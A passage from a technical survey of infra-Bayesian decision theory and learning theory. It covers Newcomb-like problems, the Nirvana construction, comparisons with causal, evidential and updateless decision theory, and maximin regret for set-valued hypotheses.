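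A policy-dependent environment takes the agent's policy, the history and the current action as inputs and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. Tit-for-tat is not an example, because it reacts only to moves the agent has already made. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, study a similar class of environments, which can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well across many of these environments, and propose using a collection of them to test self-reflection.

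### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which is named after the physicist William Newcomb and which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and has left the box empty otherwise. Aryal and colleagues use smaller payoffs, which make the arithmetic easier:

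| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 |
| Two-box | 11 | 1 |

Two-boxing gives one point more than one-boxing, whatever the predictor did. But if the predictor is reliable, agents that one-box get 10 points and agents that two-box get 1.

The difficulty for a learner depends on what the predictor can foresee. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary environment describes the problem if the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy and the agent can't make itself less predictable by randomising. In that environment, one-boxing usually yields 10 and two-boxing usually yields 1. As with the bet against Omega, a Bayesian whose hypotheses include this environment would soon learn what to do. This may be why, in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), unmodified learning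 algorithms learned to take the action with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem.

Bell and colleagues think a different version is more realistic for AI systems. A program can choose pseudorandomly, but someone with its source code may be able to work out the probabilities it uses. Their predictor therefore knows the agent's policy, including any probabilities it uses, but not which action the agent will draw from it.

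### What a value-based learner converges to

Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process as a Markov decision process in which the rewards and the probabilities of the next state may also depend on the policy. They study value-based learners, which estimate how much future reward each action will bring in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning is the best-known example.

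Suppose such a learner one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. One-boxing then brings 10p points on average and two-boxing brings 10p + 1. The policy as a whole earns

10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p

which is highest when the agent always one-boxes. But the learner compares actions, and two-boxing is always one point ahead. At p = 0.9, for example, it finds that one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing earns 10, so it two-boxes more often. The predictor responds by filling the box less often, and both estimates fall, but the gap between them stays the same. The learner ends up always two-boxing and earning 1 point a round.

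Let q_π(a | s) be the expected future reward from taking action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Bell and colleagues call π strongly ratifiable if, in every state, it takes only actions that have the highest value of q_π:

supp π(· | s) ⊆ argmaxₐ q_π(a | s)

The left side is the set of actions that π takes with positive probability. An agent that knows it is following a ratifiable policy has no reason to prefer an action that the policy avoids. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem.

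"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that if a value-based learner converges to a policy, that policy is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate if its policy converges, and that the probability of choosing an action with a nearly maximal estimate tends to one. If the limiting policy took an inferior action with positive probability, the learner would eventually estimate that action's value accurately and move away from the policy. Q-learning satisfies the accuracy assumption if it keeps exploring, its learning rates are suitable, and the environment changes continuously with the policy.

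An agent that stops exploring only has to meet the weaker condition that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Every deterministic policy, including one-boxing, meets this condition. A learner that stopped trying two-boxing early enough could therefore one-box forever, but only because it never learned that two-boxing pays more.

Every continuous Newcomblike process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but it may have several, and some may earn much less than others. Suppose an agent plays a coordination game against an opponent who draws an action from the agent's own policy. Each gets 2 points if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if their choices differ. Always choosing a is ratifiable and earns 2 points. Always choosing b is also ratifiable but earns 1 point. Choosing a with probability 1/3 and b otherwise is ratifiable too, but earns only 2/3 of a point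 on average.

### Learners that never settle

A learner may fail to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1976, an agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death knows the agent's policy and goes to the city where he expects to find the agent. The agent earns 10 points if it escapes him. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which is also the best policy and earns 5 points on average.

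An ε-greedy learner, which takes the action with the highest estimated value except for a small and shrinking amount of exploration, can't converge to this policy because it never mixes evenly. When it mostly stays in Damascus, Death mostly goes there too, and its occasional trips to Aleppo go well, so it switches to Aleppo, where the same thing happens. Even if it spends half its nights in each city in the long run, Death usually finds it, because Death responds to its current policy. With an exploration rate of 1%, the learner escapes on about 2% of nights.

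Softmax learners mix more gradually, choosing each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value divided by a "temperature" that falls over time. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of the problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 points instead of 0. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to flee with probability 2/3. In simulations of at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds for each of many rates of temperature decrease, the learner reliably reached this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

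Bell and colleagues proved that even a slowly cooling softmax learner almost surely never converges in a problem they constructed, the Repellor Problem. The problem has three actions arranged in a ring. The expected reward of each action is the probability that the policy gives to the next action in the ring, plus an extra term that applies only when all three probabilities are at least 1/4. Near the uniform policy, the extra term favours whichever action is already the most probable. The uniform policy is the only ratifiable one, but the extra term pushes the learner away whenever it comes close.

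The Repellor Problem is artificial, but a form of rock-paper-scissors seems to have the same effect. The opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent, and the agent gets 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. If the agent mostly plays rock, the opponent does too, and paper looks best. Once the agent has moved to paper, scissors looks best. In simulations, ε-greedy learners cycled through the moves in phases that grew longer, much like the coin forecaster's stretches of error on the doubling sequence. Bell and colleagues believe that neither kind of learner converges in this game, but could not prove it.

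These learners fail because they assign values to actions, while the environment responds to the agent's whole policy. Bell and colleagues mention that a learner could instead learn the value of each policy directly, but say it is not yet clear how practical this would be. An infra-Bayesian agent already compares whole policies.

### The Nirvana construction

Comparing policies by their worst case is not enough by itself. If the agent's credal set for Newcomb's problem allows either prediction, one-boxing is worth min(10, 0) = 0 and two-boxing is worth min(11, 1) = 1. Randomising doesn't help, because an agent that one-boxes with probability p is guaranteed only 1 − p. The maximin agent therefore two-boxes to guard against an error that, by assumption, this predictor doesn't make.

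The agent needs a hypothesis that rules out wrong predictions. That is awkward to express as a set of ordinary environments, because an ordinary environment receives the agent's actions but not its policy. Appel and Kosoy (2020), in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, solve this in three steps:

1. For every policy the agent could have, they write down an environment in which the predictor has predicted that policy.
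2. If the agent ever acts differently from the prediction, the environment sends it to "Nirvana", an imaginary observation that ends the history and counts as infinite reward.
3. The hypothesis is the set of all these environments, and the agent judges each policy by its worst case in the set.

| | Prediction is "one-box" | Prediction is "two-box" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | Nirvana | **10** |
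| Two-box | Nirvana | 1 | 1 |

Each policy is evaluated in its worst-case environment, which is never one that leads to Nirvana. This leaves only the environment where the prediction of that policy is correct, so one-boxing earns ten times as much as two-boxing.

The agent had to simulate the predictor in the diagonal argument, but it doesn't need to for this calculation, because the hypothesis contains only the consequences of each possible prediction. For each candidate policy, the agent finds the prediction with the worst outcome, which is the correct prediction. The calculation is the same even if the predictor is far more powerful than the agent or uses a method that no computer could reproduce. It also avoids the contradiction in the game where the agent earns a point by pressing the button that the predictor did not forecast. Each button is worth zero if the forecast is right and Nirvana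 if it is wrong, so both have a worst case of zero, and the agent concludes that it can't win.

Because of this, the agent doesn't have to model the predictor, but it still has to search for a good policy. That search can be infeasible if the agent has to consider every policy separately, as in the earlier example, where ten presses allow 2¹⁰²³ policies.

The construction would be dangerous if the agent could pursue Nirvana, because an agent that thought it had any chance of infinite reward would ignore everything else. Appel and Kosoy prevent this by requiring that, for every policy, the set contains at least one environment that never leads to Nirvana. They also allow only deterministic policies. If the set for Newcomb's problem contained only the two deterministic predictions, an agent that could toss a private coin would contradict either one half the time, so tossing the coin would appear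 infinitely valuable. A coin therefore has to be part of the environment, as in a version of Death in Damascus where the agent can pay for a random choice of city.

The agent never receives the imaginary reward. If it one-boxes and finds the box empty, it has observed something with probability zero in every environment of the set, so it drops the hypothesis. The value of 10 is guaranteed only while the hypothesis is true.

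Infinite reward is awkward, and Appel and Kosoy say that it would be cleaner to count Nirvana as the maximum reward in every later round. Gelb uses a version of this in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*. She treats a wrong prediction as a logical contradiction and removes the probability of any history that contains one. She uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, so the missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss, as if those histories had zero loss. On the corresponding reward scale, a distribution whose remaining probability totals λ is an a-measure with scale λ and offset 1 − λ.

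The finite version is weaker because Nature avoids a wrong prediction only if it expects to lose more from being exposed than it gains from the error. According to Appel and Kosoy, finite Nirvana may not suffice when the predicted situation is very unlikely or far in the future.

### Errors that never come to light

Even infinite Nirvana fails if the agent never gets a chance to prove the predictor wrong. Suppose both boxes are transparent. One contains $1, and the predictor puts $100 in the other if it expects the agent to take only that box when it sees that it is full. The best policy is to take only the $100 box when it is full, because the predictor then fills it and the agent leaves with $100.

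| Agent's policy | Prediction is "one if full, both if empty" | Prediction is "always both" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One if full, both if empty | $100 | $1 | $1 |
| Always both | Nirvana | $1 | $1 |

The problem arises in the first row, where the predictor wrongly expects the agent always to take both boxes and so leaves the large box empty. The agent sees the empty box and takes both, as predicted. It would have behaved differently if the box were full, but it never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction and Nirvana never follows. Nature can therefore choose this environment, and the two policies have the same worst case.

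The problem is the hypothesis, not a lack of evidence about the real predictor. The hypothesis was supposed to represent an infallible predictor, but it also includes environments where the predictor is wrong and its error is never detected. With the real predictor, an agent that adopted the first policy would find the box full and collect $100.

The problem disappears if the predictor is slightly unreliable. Suppose that when it expects the agent to take both boxes, it still fills the large box by mistake 1% of the time. If it wrongly expects this of an agent with the first policy, the agent has a 1% chance of finding the large box full, taking only that box and contradicting the prediction. Even a 1% chance of infinite reward makes the expected reward infinite, so nature stops choosing the wrong prediction. The first policy is now worth $100 and the second only $2.

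With finite Nirvana, the repair works only if the game is repeated. Gelb analyses this problem with the original sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000. She scores losses from 0 for leaving with everything to 1 for leaving with nothing, and an exposed error cancels all losses in the run. With an error rate of 1%, always taking both boxes and taking one box when it is full each have a worst-case loss of about 0.99 in a single episode. Always taking both boxes still loses 0.99 per episode however long the game lasts. In her model, the policy that takes one box when it is full loses about 0.37 per episode over 100 episodes and 0.04 over 1,000, and its loss approaches 0.001, its loss when the predictor is right about it. Each wrong prediction carries a 1% risk of exposure, so nature can't profitably make more than about 100 of them, and in a long run these hardly affect the average.

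### Pseudocausality

Gelb separates the two cases by whether the problem is pseudocausal. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy whose possible histories are all consistent with π* is also optimal.

The transparent-box problem with a perfect predictor violates this condition. An agent that always takes both boxes always finds the large one empty, and in that case the best policy would also take both. The agent therefore never visibly departs from the best policy, but it earns $1 instead of $100. If the predictor occasionally fills the large box by mistake, the agent sometimes takes both boxes when the large one is full, which the best policy would not do, so the condition holds.

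Gelb proves that if a problem is pseudocausal, the best worst-case loss in her model approaches the lowest loss possible in the real problem as the number of episodes grows. She also proves a version for discounted rewards, in which policies that become optimal in her model as the agent grows more patient also become optimal in the real problem.

Perfect prediction does not by itself violate pseudocausality. Suppose the predictor leaves the large box empty exactly when it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. A false prediction would put the agent in front of an empty box, where it would take only that box and expose the error. According to Appel and Kosoy, a perfect predictor causes no difficulty if the agent accepts a loss in a bad situation to stop that situation from arising,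 but it does if the agent gives something up in a good situation so that the situation can arise, because a false prediction can then keep the agent from reaching that situation.

Appel and Kosoy can also represent the difficult cases, but not with ordinary environments. One method allows events with infinitesimal probability, so that nature can never quite exclude Nirvana. Another drops Nirvana and uses a belief function, which assigns each policy its own set of a-measures. For the transparent boxes, the belief function assigns the best policy a single outcome, in which the box is full and the agent takes $100.

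They prove that any collection of policy-dependent environments can be represented in this second way, provided that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on the present and that the same limit on this effect holds for the whole collection. A predictor that fills the box if it expects the agent to one-box in the next 100 rounds meets this requirement. One that fills it only if it expects the agent to one-box forever does not, because a change a million rounds away would affect what the agent finds in the box today.

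### How accurate must the predictor be?

Real predictors make mistakes. Aryal and colleagues model one with accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, facing an agent that one-boxes with probability p. It predicts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

This is α if the agent always one-boxes and 1 − α if it never does. A full box adds 10 points to the agent's reward, and two-boxing adds 1 point whether the box is full or not. The expected reward is therefore

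10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

The reward rises with p when 20α is greater than 11, so one-boxing is best if the predictor's accuracy α exceeds 0.55, and two-boxing is best if it is lower. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5 points. With the original sums, the threshold is only 0.5005, because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

The Nirvana construction gives the same threshold for deterministic policies, provided the agent reaches Nirvana when it departs from the policy written into the environment, rather than whenever the box's contents are wrong for its action. The policy in the environment then represents the information the predictor uses, and the predictor can still predict the wrong action with probability 1 − α. One-boxing is worth 10α and two-boxing is worth 11 − 10α, which are equal when α = 0.55.

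Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on this problem. Their software lets the agent's belief depend directly on the policy instead of using Nirvana. It calculates the expected reward of each policy on a grid and draws an action from the best one. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent's behaviour and reward matched the optimum at the predictor accuracies they simulated. The agent switched to one-boxing at an accuracy of 0.55.

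The result confirms that the program works, but it is weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they acknowledge that it had nothing to learn. There was also no Knightian uncertainty, so any program that calculated the expected reward of whole policies would have made the same choices. They also report optimal behaviour in Death in Damascus and the coordination game. Bell and colleagues' learners may fail to converge in these games or may settle on an inferior policy, but they had to discover the rewards by trial and error.

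### Causal, evidential and updateless decision theory

Philosophers usually discuss Newcomb's problem as a dispute between two theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory recommends the action that causes the best results, which is two-boxing because the contents of the boxes are already fixed. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the results, which is one-boxing because it is good evidence that the opaque box is full. Updateless decision theory evaluates policies instead of actions. An updateless agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under its original beliefs and carries it out whatever it later observes.

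Gelb compares the first two with infra-Bayesianism on several problems, including two in which evidential decision theory also goes wrong. In XOR blackmail, an agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether the house is infested and can predict what the agent will do. He sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent won't pay. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $100. After tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads.

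| | Newcomb's problem | XOR blackmail | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy and its value | One-box: $1,000,000 | Refuse: −$10,000 | Pay: $4,950 |
| The alternative | Two-box: $1,000 | Pay: −$10,990 | Refuse: $0 |
| Causal | Two-box | **Refuse** | Refuse |
| Evidential | **One-box** | Pay | Refuse |
| Updateless | **One-box** | **Refuse** | **Pay** |
| Infra-Bayesian | **One-box** | **Refuse** | **Pay** |

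Evidential decision theory recommends paying the blackmailer because, once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that the house has no termites. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. A policy of paying only raises the agent's probability of receiving the letter from 1% to 99%.

In Newcomb's problem, an infra-Bayesian agent behaves exactly like an evidential agent that gives wrong predictions a probability of zero. The two behave differently in counterfactual mugging, so Nirvana is not just another form of evidential reasoning. After heads, the evidential agent compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. The infra-Bayesian update also keeps the value of the tails branch, weighted by its probability of one half, as an offset. In the environment with the prediction "pays", tails would have brought $10,000, so the offset is $5,000. Paying there is worth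 5,000 − 100/2 = $4,950, and refusing leads to Nirvana. In the environment with the prediction "refuses", the offset is zero, refusing is worth nothing, and paying leads to Nirvana. The worst cases are $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent pays, as it would have planned to before the toss.

Appel and Kosoy prove that the agreement with updateless decision theory is exact when the agent's hypothesis is a single policy-dependent environment. If the hypothesis is a set of such environments, the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case in the set, which they call maximin updateless decision theory. Gelb compares her version with functional decision theory, a closely related theory in which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure is used, including inside a predictor. She considers infra-Bayesianism an approximation to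 functional decision theory, with the advantage that its definitions are precise enough to run as code.

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asked why, if the trouble comes from causal decision theory, an agent shouldn't keep ordinary Bayesian beliefs and combine them with updateless decision theory. The main answer in the discussion was that such an agent depends on realizability. It makes the right choice in every column of the table if its prior describes the predictor correctly, but it can't count on having such a prior. These decision problems therefore show that an agent with sets of environments can reach the updateless answer without a complete model of the predictor, but not that an agent needs such sets.

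The table judges each theory by the average reward of its policy, a standard that a causal decision theorist can reject. Bell and colleagues note that philosophers still disagree about whether rational choices must be ratifiable, a requirement that would rule out one-boxing in their version of Newcomb's problem. Appel and Kosoy call their own analysis "cheating, in a sense" because the agent starts with the correct description of each problem. They are much more interested in whether an agent with a broad prior could learn the description by facing the problem repeatedly. Gelb gives a partial answer. If an agent has the right set of environments among its hypotheses and achieves low regret in repeated play, it must converge to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and to refusing to pay in XOR blackmail.

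### Removing the boundary between agent and environment

In all of these models, the agent is separate from its environment, and the predictor's knowledge of the policy is a separate assumption. Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes the boundary between agent and environment. Kosoy told AXRP in 2021 that she had a programme for applying infra-Bayesianism to embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of their environment. A physicalist hypothesis describes the physical universe and the outputs of computer programs together, including the agent's own program, and may leave Knightian uncertainty about both. The agent uses it to work out which programs the universe is running, and its preferences concern those programs and their outputs. A predictor that simulates the agent is then another place where the agent's program runs. The theory's main difficulty, the monotonicity problem, is that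 it allows only preferences under which running additional programs never makes the universe worse. Many people would reject this restriction, because if a person's life is a computation, a physicalist agent can prefer a happy life to a miserable one but can't prefer no life to a miserable one.

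## Regret when each hypothesis is a set of environments

Ordinary regret compares the agent with someone who knows the true environment, which is a demanding standard for an agent that can't describe that environment. Appel and Kosoy instead compare the agent with someone who knows which set-valued hypothesis is true, but not what nature will choose from the set.

### Consistency and maximin regret

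In each round the agent chooses an action a, observes o, and works out its reward r(a, o), a number between 0 and 1. A set-valued hypothesis M maps each action a to a credal set M(a) of distributions over observations, which one can think of as nature's menu for that action. An environment θ is consistent with M if, for every history h and every action a,

θ(h, a) ∈ M(a)

M is a true hypothesis if the true environment is consistent with it. The environment can use a different option allowed by M at each step, and which one it uses may depend on everything the agent has done so far. The definition also covers episodes of many steps if we treat the policy for a whole episode as one action and the record of the episode as the observation.

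The reward that an action guarantees under M, and the best such guarantee, are

f_M(a) = min { E_P[r(a, o)] : P ∈ M(a) }

V_M = maxₐ f_M(a)

The maximin regret of a policy π against M over T rounds is then

Reg(π, M, T) = max { T·V_M − E[ Σₜ r(aₜ, oₜ) ] : θ consistent with M }

where the expectation is over the histories that π and θ produce together.

Suppose the left button lights its lamp half the time, and the hypothesis is that the right button lights its lamp with a probability of at least 0.7 in every round. The guarantee is 0.7, so the benchmark for 1,000 rounds is 700 points. Suppose also that the right button's true chance is always 0.8. An agent that spends 100 rounds on the left button and 900 on the right expects 50 + 720 = 770 points. Its ordinary regret is 30, because always pressing right would have earned 800, but it is 70 points ahead of the maximin benchmark. This surplus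 does not reduce the agent's maximin regret, because the formula takes the maximum over every environment consistent with M. If the right button's chance is exactly 0.7, the agent expects 50 + 630 = 680 points, so its maximin regret is 20.

A hypothesis of this form doesn't link the credal sets of different actions. In the earlier game of guessing the colour of a ball, tossing a coin raised the guarantee from 0.3 to 0.5 because no single urn was bad for both guesses. Here nature can pick an urn with few red balls for "guess red" and a different urn, with few black balls, for "guess black". The coin helps only if "toss a coin and guess accordingly" is listed as a third action with its own credal set.

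Kosoy and Pathak note that the maximin benchmark is easier to match than the best choice in hindsight. With a fixed list of actions, this is because the action with the best guarantee would have averaged at least V_M whatever nature did, and the best action in hindsight would have done at least as well.

### Several hypotheses can be true at once

Different set-valued hypotheses can be true at the same time, whereas two different single-environment hypotheses exclude each other. If the right button's chance is always 0.8, then "at least 0.7", "at least 0.75" and "at least 0.8" are all true, while "at least 0.9" is false.

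Suppose a policy's maximin regret is at most R against every hypothesis in the class. Then for each true hypothesis M, the policy's expected reward is at least T·V_M − R. All these inequalities hold together, so the agent earns at least

T · max { V_M : M true } − R

With R = 100 and 10,000 rounds, the agent with the right button expects at least 7,900 points, although it wasn't told which of the four hypotheses were true. Appel and Kosoy point out that such a learner therefore exploits an environment that isn't hostile, even though it judges each hypothesis by its worst case. A narrower true hypothesis never guarantees less than a wider one, so adding narrow hypotheses can raise the benchmark but never lower it, though R usually grows with the class of hypotheses.

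The true hypotheses may still have different optimal actions. If the left button's chance of reward is 0.5, left is optimal under the hypothesis that the right button's chance is at least 0.4, and right is optimal under the hypothesis that it is at least 0.6. When both are true, a learner can still have low regret against both by pressing right as long as that goes well and returning to left if it stops going well.

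### What the agent learns and what it never learns

Kosoy and Pathak describe the learning problem, which they call a robust bandit, as a game:

1. Before the first round, nature picks one hypothesis from the class and keeps it for the whole game. The agent knows the class but not the pick.
2. In each round, the agent chooses an action.
3. Nature picks any distribution from the credal set that its hypothesis assigns to this action, and draws an observation from it.
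4. The agent sees the observation and collects the reward.

The agent is uncertain about which hypothesis nature has picked and which distribution it will pick in each round. Nature picks the hypothesis once, so the agent can accumulate evidence about it over the rounds. Nature picks the distribution again every round, and its earlier choices don't restrict later ones. The agent's uncertainty about the distribution is therefore Knightian and remains however long the game lasts.

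The agent may never find out which hypothesis nature picked. If the choice was between "at least 0.3" and "at least 0.6" and nature always uses 0.8, no amount of data will show which one it was, but the agent's reward already exceeds both guarantees. Kosoy and Pathak note that their own algorithm likewise doesn't need to learn about possibilities that nature never uses.

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on a bandit with only Knightian uncertainty. The first arm gives a point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism sets both probabilities anew in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average of 0.4 points per round. It would keep pulling that arm even if the first arm gave more points for a thousand rounds, because under its one hypothesis the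 first arm's probability could drop to 0.3 at any moment. It would behave differently if its hypothesis class also contained a hypothesis like "the first arm gives a point with probability at least 0.6".

The researchers compared this agent with Bayesians who were certain of one corner of the permitted region. A Bayesian certain that the first arm pays 0.7 and the second 0.4 pulls the first arm, and in the worst case falls 0.5 points a round behind the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent falls behind by at most 0.3. This is a weak result, because few Bayesians would start with such a prior, and Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region also pulls the second arm. The test does show that the infra-Bayesian agent can act on the intervals alone, while a Bayesian also needs a prior, which the intervals don't supply.

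### Learnability, and why traps defeat it

A class of hypotheses is learnable if some way of behaving brings the agent's regret towards zero on all of them, given enough time. The standard definition uses a discount factor γ below 1. The reward in round t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹, and the weights add up to one. When γ is 0.999, roughly the first thousand rounds matter, and as γ approaches 1 a fixed amount of exploration costs the agent less and less. Let W_γ(π, M) be the lowest expected discounted reward of policy π over the environments consistent with M. The class is learnable if there is a family of policies π_γ such that, for every M in the class,

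max { W_γ(π, M) : all π } − W_γ(π_γ, M) → 0 as γ → 1

When each hypothesis contains a single environment, this definition reduces to the classical one in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, which also gives a pair of environments that no agent can learn. In the first, pressing left in round one leads to heaven, where every round is worth a point forever, and pressing right leads to hell, where no round is worth anything. In the second, the buttons are swapped. An agent that starts by pressing left with probability p has a regret of 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. One of these is always at least 1/2, however patient the agent is, because it can only find out which environment it is in by making a choice it can't reverse.

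A trap, such as hell in this example, is a state that permanently keeps regret away from zero. Using sets doesn't help with traps, because a single environment is a set with one member, so an infra-Bayesian fails on the same pair. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls this a big open question for both theories, since the real world is full of traps, death being the most obvious. Learning theorists mostly restrict themselves to classes without them. The robust bandit has no traps, because each action has the same menu in every round, whatever happened before. If the environment has states, one can require it to be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability one, whatever nature does. Kosoy proved that classes of such hypotheses with finitely many states are learnable.

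For a robust bandit with a finite list of actions, the proof of learnability is short. The agent mostly takes the action with the best average reward so far, and tries the others at a rate that falls towards zero but never reaches it. Suppose the left button's chance of giving a point is 0.5, and nature tries to mislead the agent by setting the right button's chance to 0.8 for the first 1,000 presses and to 0.3 from then on. Ignoring exploration, the agent keeps pressing right until that button's average has fallen to 0.5, which takes another 1,500 presses. By then it has collected 800 + 450 = 1,250 points, the same as 2,500 presses of the left button would have earned, because the extra points it gained before the change offset the points it lost afterwards.

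This strategy doesn't use the hypotheses, so an agent with only a few actions doesn't need set-valued hypotheses. It could also use Exp3. Set-valued hypotheses become useful when there are too many actions to try one by one and a hypothesis lets the agent infer from some actions what others guarantee.

An agent can also start with a prior over the hypotheses and choose the policy with the highest average guarantee, weighted by the prior. If a countable class is learnable and every hypothesis in it has positive prior probability, such policies learn the class. The prior matters in practice, because an average regret of 0.001 allows a regret of 0.1 against a hypothesis with prior probability 0.01.

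### Why not average over the set?

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Kosoy why a Bayesian couldn't simply put a probability distribution over the members of the convex set. The agent would then do well on environments inside the set and badly on those outside it, which seems to be all that using the set achieves.

Kosoy answered that the average is again a single distribution, so it still assigns probabilities to things the agent knows nothing about. Suppose the agent knows only that the right button's chance of giving a point is between 0.3 and 0.8 in each round. One possible mixture draws the chance uniformly from this range, independently each round. This is equivalent to a fixed chance of 0.55, so the agent prefers the right button to a left button that gives 0.5 points. It never changes its mind, because under this mixture earlier rounds carry no information about later ones. If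 the chance is in fact always 0.3, the agent forever gets an average of 0.2 points less per round than the left button would give.

Another mixture draws the chance once and keeps it fixed. An agent with this mixture does learn from the record, but it is certain that the chance never changes, the same assumption that made the coin forecaster fail on the doubling sequence. Richer mixtures cover more cases, but a mixture can give positive weight to at most countably many environments, and an agent can only compute with those simpler than itself. The set also contains environments that react to the agent's past presses in ways the agent could never calculate.

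A learner can satisfy every guarantee on its class and still behave absurdly outside it. *Performance guarantees* gives an example that can be adapted to the buttons. Suppose pressing left earns one point and pressing right earns nothing, and in every environment in the class the lamp lights with a fixed chance that depends only on the button. A policy presses right as long as the lamp alternates between lit and dark, starting with lit, and presses left forever once the pattern breaks. In every environment in the class, the pattern breaks so quickly that the policy loses fewer than 2.2 points on average, so its regret is very low. But if the lamp does alternate in this way, the policy keeps pressing right and never earns a point.

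Low regret is a weaker condition than being the best policy under a prior. A Bayesian that maximised expected reward and knew that its presses didn't affect the lamp would always press left. Without that knowledge, it can make repeated mistakes. For example, the lamp might flash a message in Morse code promising a long run of rewards if the agent presses right until round n. The rewards don't arrive, and the lamp flashes a new promise. Under a contrived prior, the Bayesian keeps complying. An infra-Bayesian with a similarly contrived prior over sets can make the same mistake, so this example gives no reason to prefer sets.

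The result with a reflective oracle showed that a sufficiently rich mixture can do better than Kosoy's answer suggests. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had proved in 2011 that a version of Solomonoff induction learns that every second bit is fixed, whatever process produces the others. They left open whether it also learns when those bits are biased but not fixed. So the objection has some force for idealised predictors, but much less for an agent that must calculate its mixture and act on it.

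### Does realizability return one level up?

The regret bound applies only if some hypothesis in the class is true, which resembles the realizability assumption. Kosoy and Pathak explicitly assume that the class is known and contains the true hypothesis, but in their setting each hypothesis specifies the environment only in part.

The new assumption is nonetheless much weaker. One hypothesis, "anything may happen", is true of every environment and takes no computing power to state. An agent can always include it to ensure that its class contains a true hypothesis. But this hypothesis guarantees only the worst possible reward. A class of sets is therefore more or less useful depending on how much reward its best true hypothesis guarantees.

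The household robot's model was wrong only about the cellar. With a set-valued hypothesis, the robot can keep its precise predictions for the other rooms and allow anything to happen in the cellar. The benchmark is then the best plan whose success doesn't depend on the cellar, and the earlier penalty of half a point per round disappears. Appel and Kosoy give a similar example, in which fixed probabilities describe a robot's movements and the objects around it fairly well, but only a set can describe the people, who may react to how the robot treated them before.

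A hypothesis can be useful even if it leaves out the rule that governs the environment. Suppose a lamp is worth one point whenever it lights, and it stays dark in exactly the square-free rounds, meaning those whose number is not divisible by any square larger than 1. No environment with finitely many states produces this sequence, but the sequence does satisfy the simple hypothesis that the lamp lights in every round divisible by 4 or 9 and may do anything in the others. Those rounds make up 12 of every 36, so the hypothesis guarantees a third of a point per round. The real lamp lights in about 39% of rounds, so an agent with low regret against this hypothesis can waste at most about 0.06 points a round on pointless actions, even if it doesn't know what a square-free number is. If the hypothesis also includes the rounds divisible by 25, the limit falls to about 0.03. A learner that has low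 regret only against finite-state environments has no such limit, because the sequence is so improbable under all of them that the learner's behaviour on it barely affects its regret.

Some strong assumptions remain. The hypothesis has to hold in every round, so the hypothesis that a button always gives a reward of at least 0.7 is falsified by a single reward of 0.69. The agent can protect itself by using a slightly wider set, but this slightly lowers the guarantee. The agent also needs to know its reward function, and the class of hypotheses must be learnable. Nobody has shown that a class can be both rich enough for the real world and small enough to compute with. Kosoy thinks it is natural to assume that a suitable prior exists, partly because deep learning gets broad abilities out of simple algorithms. *Performance guarantees* is sceptical and calls the general guarantees proved so far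 "pretty weak".

### Good luck can pay for waste

One reason for that verdict is that a regret bound limits only total regret. When the right button pays 0.8 and the best true hypothesis in the class guarantees 0.7, the agent may lose 0.1 points in every round without exceeding the bound. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. When the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, it is doing better than any of its hypotheses guarantees, so the bound no longer prevents it from touching the stove.

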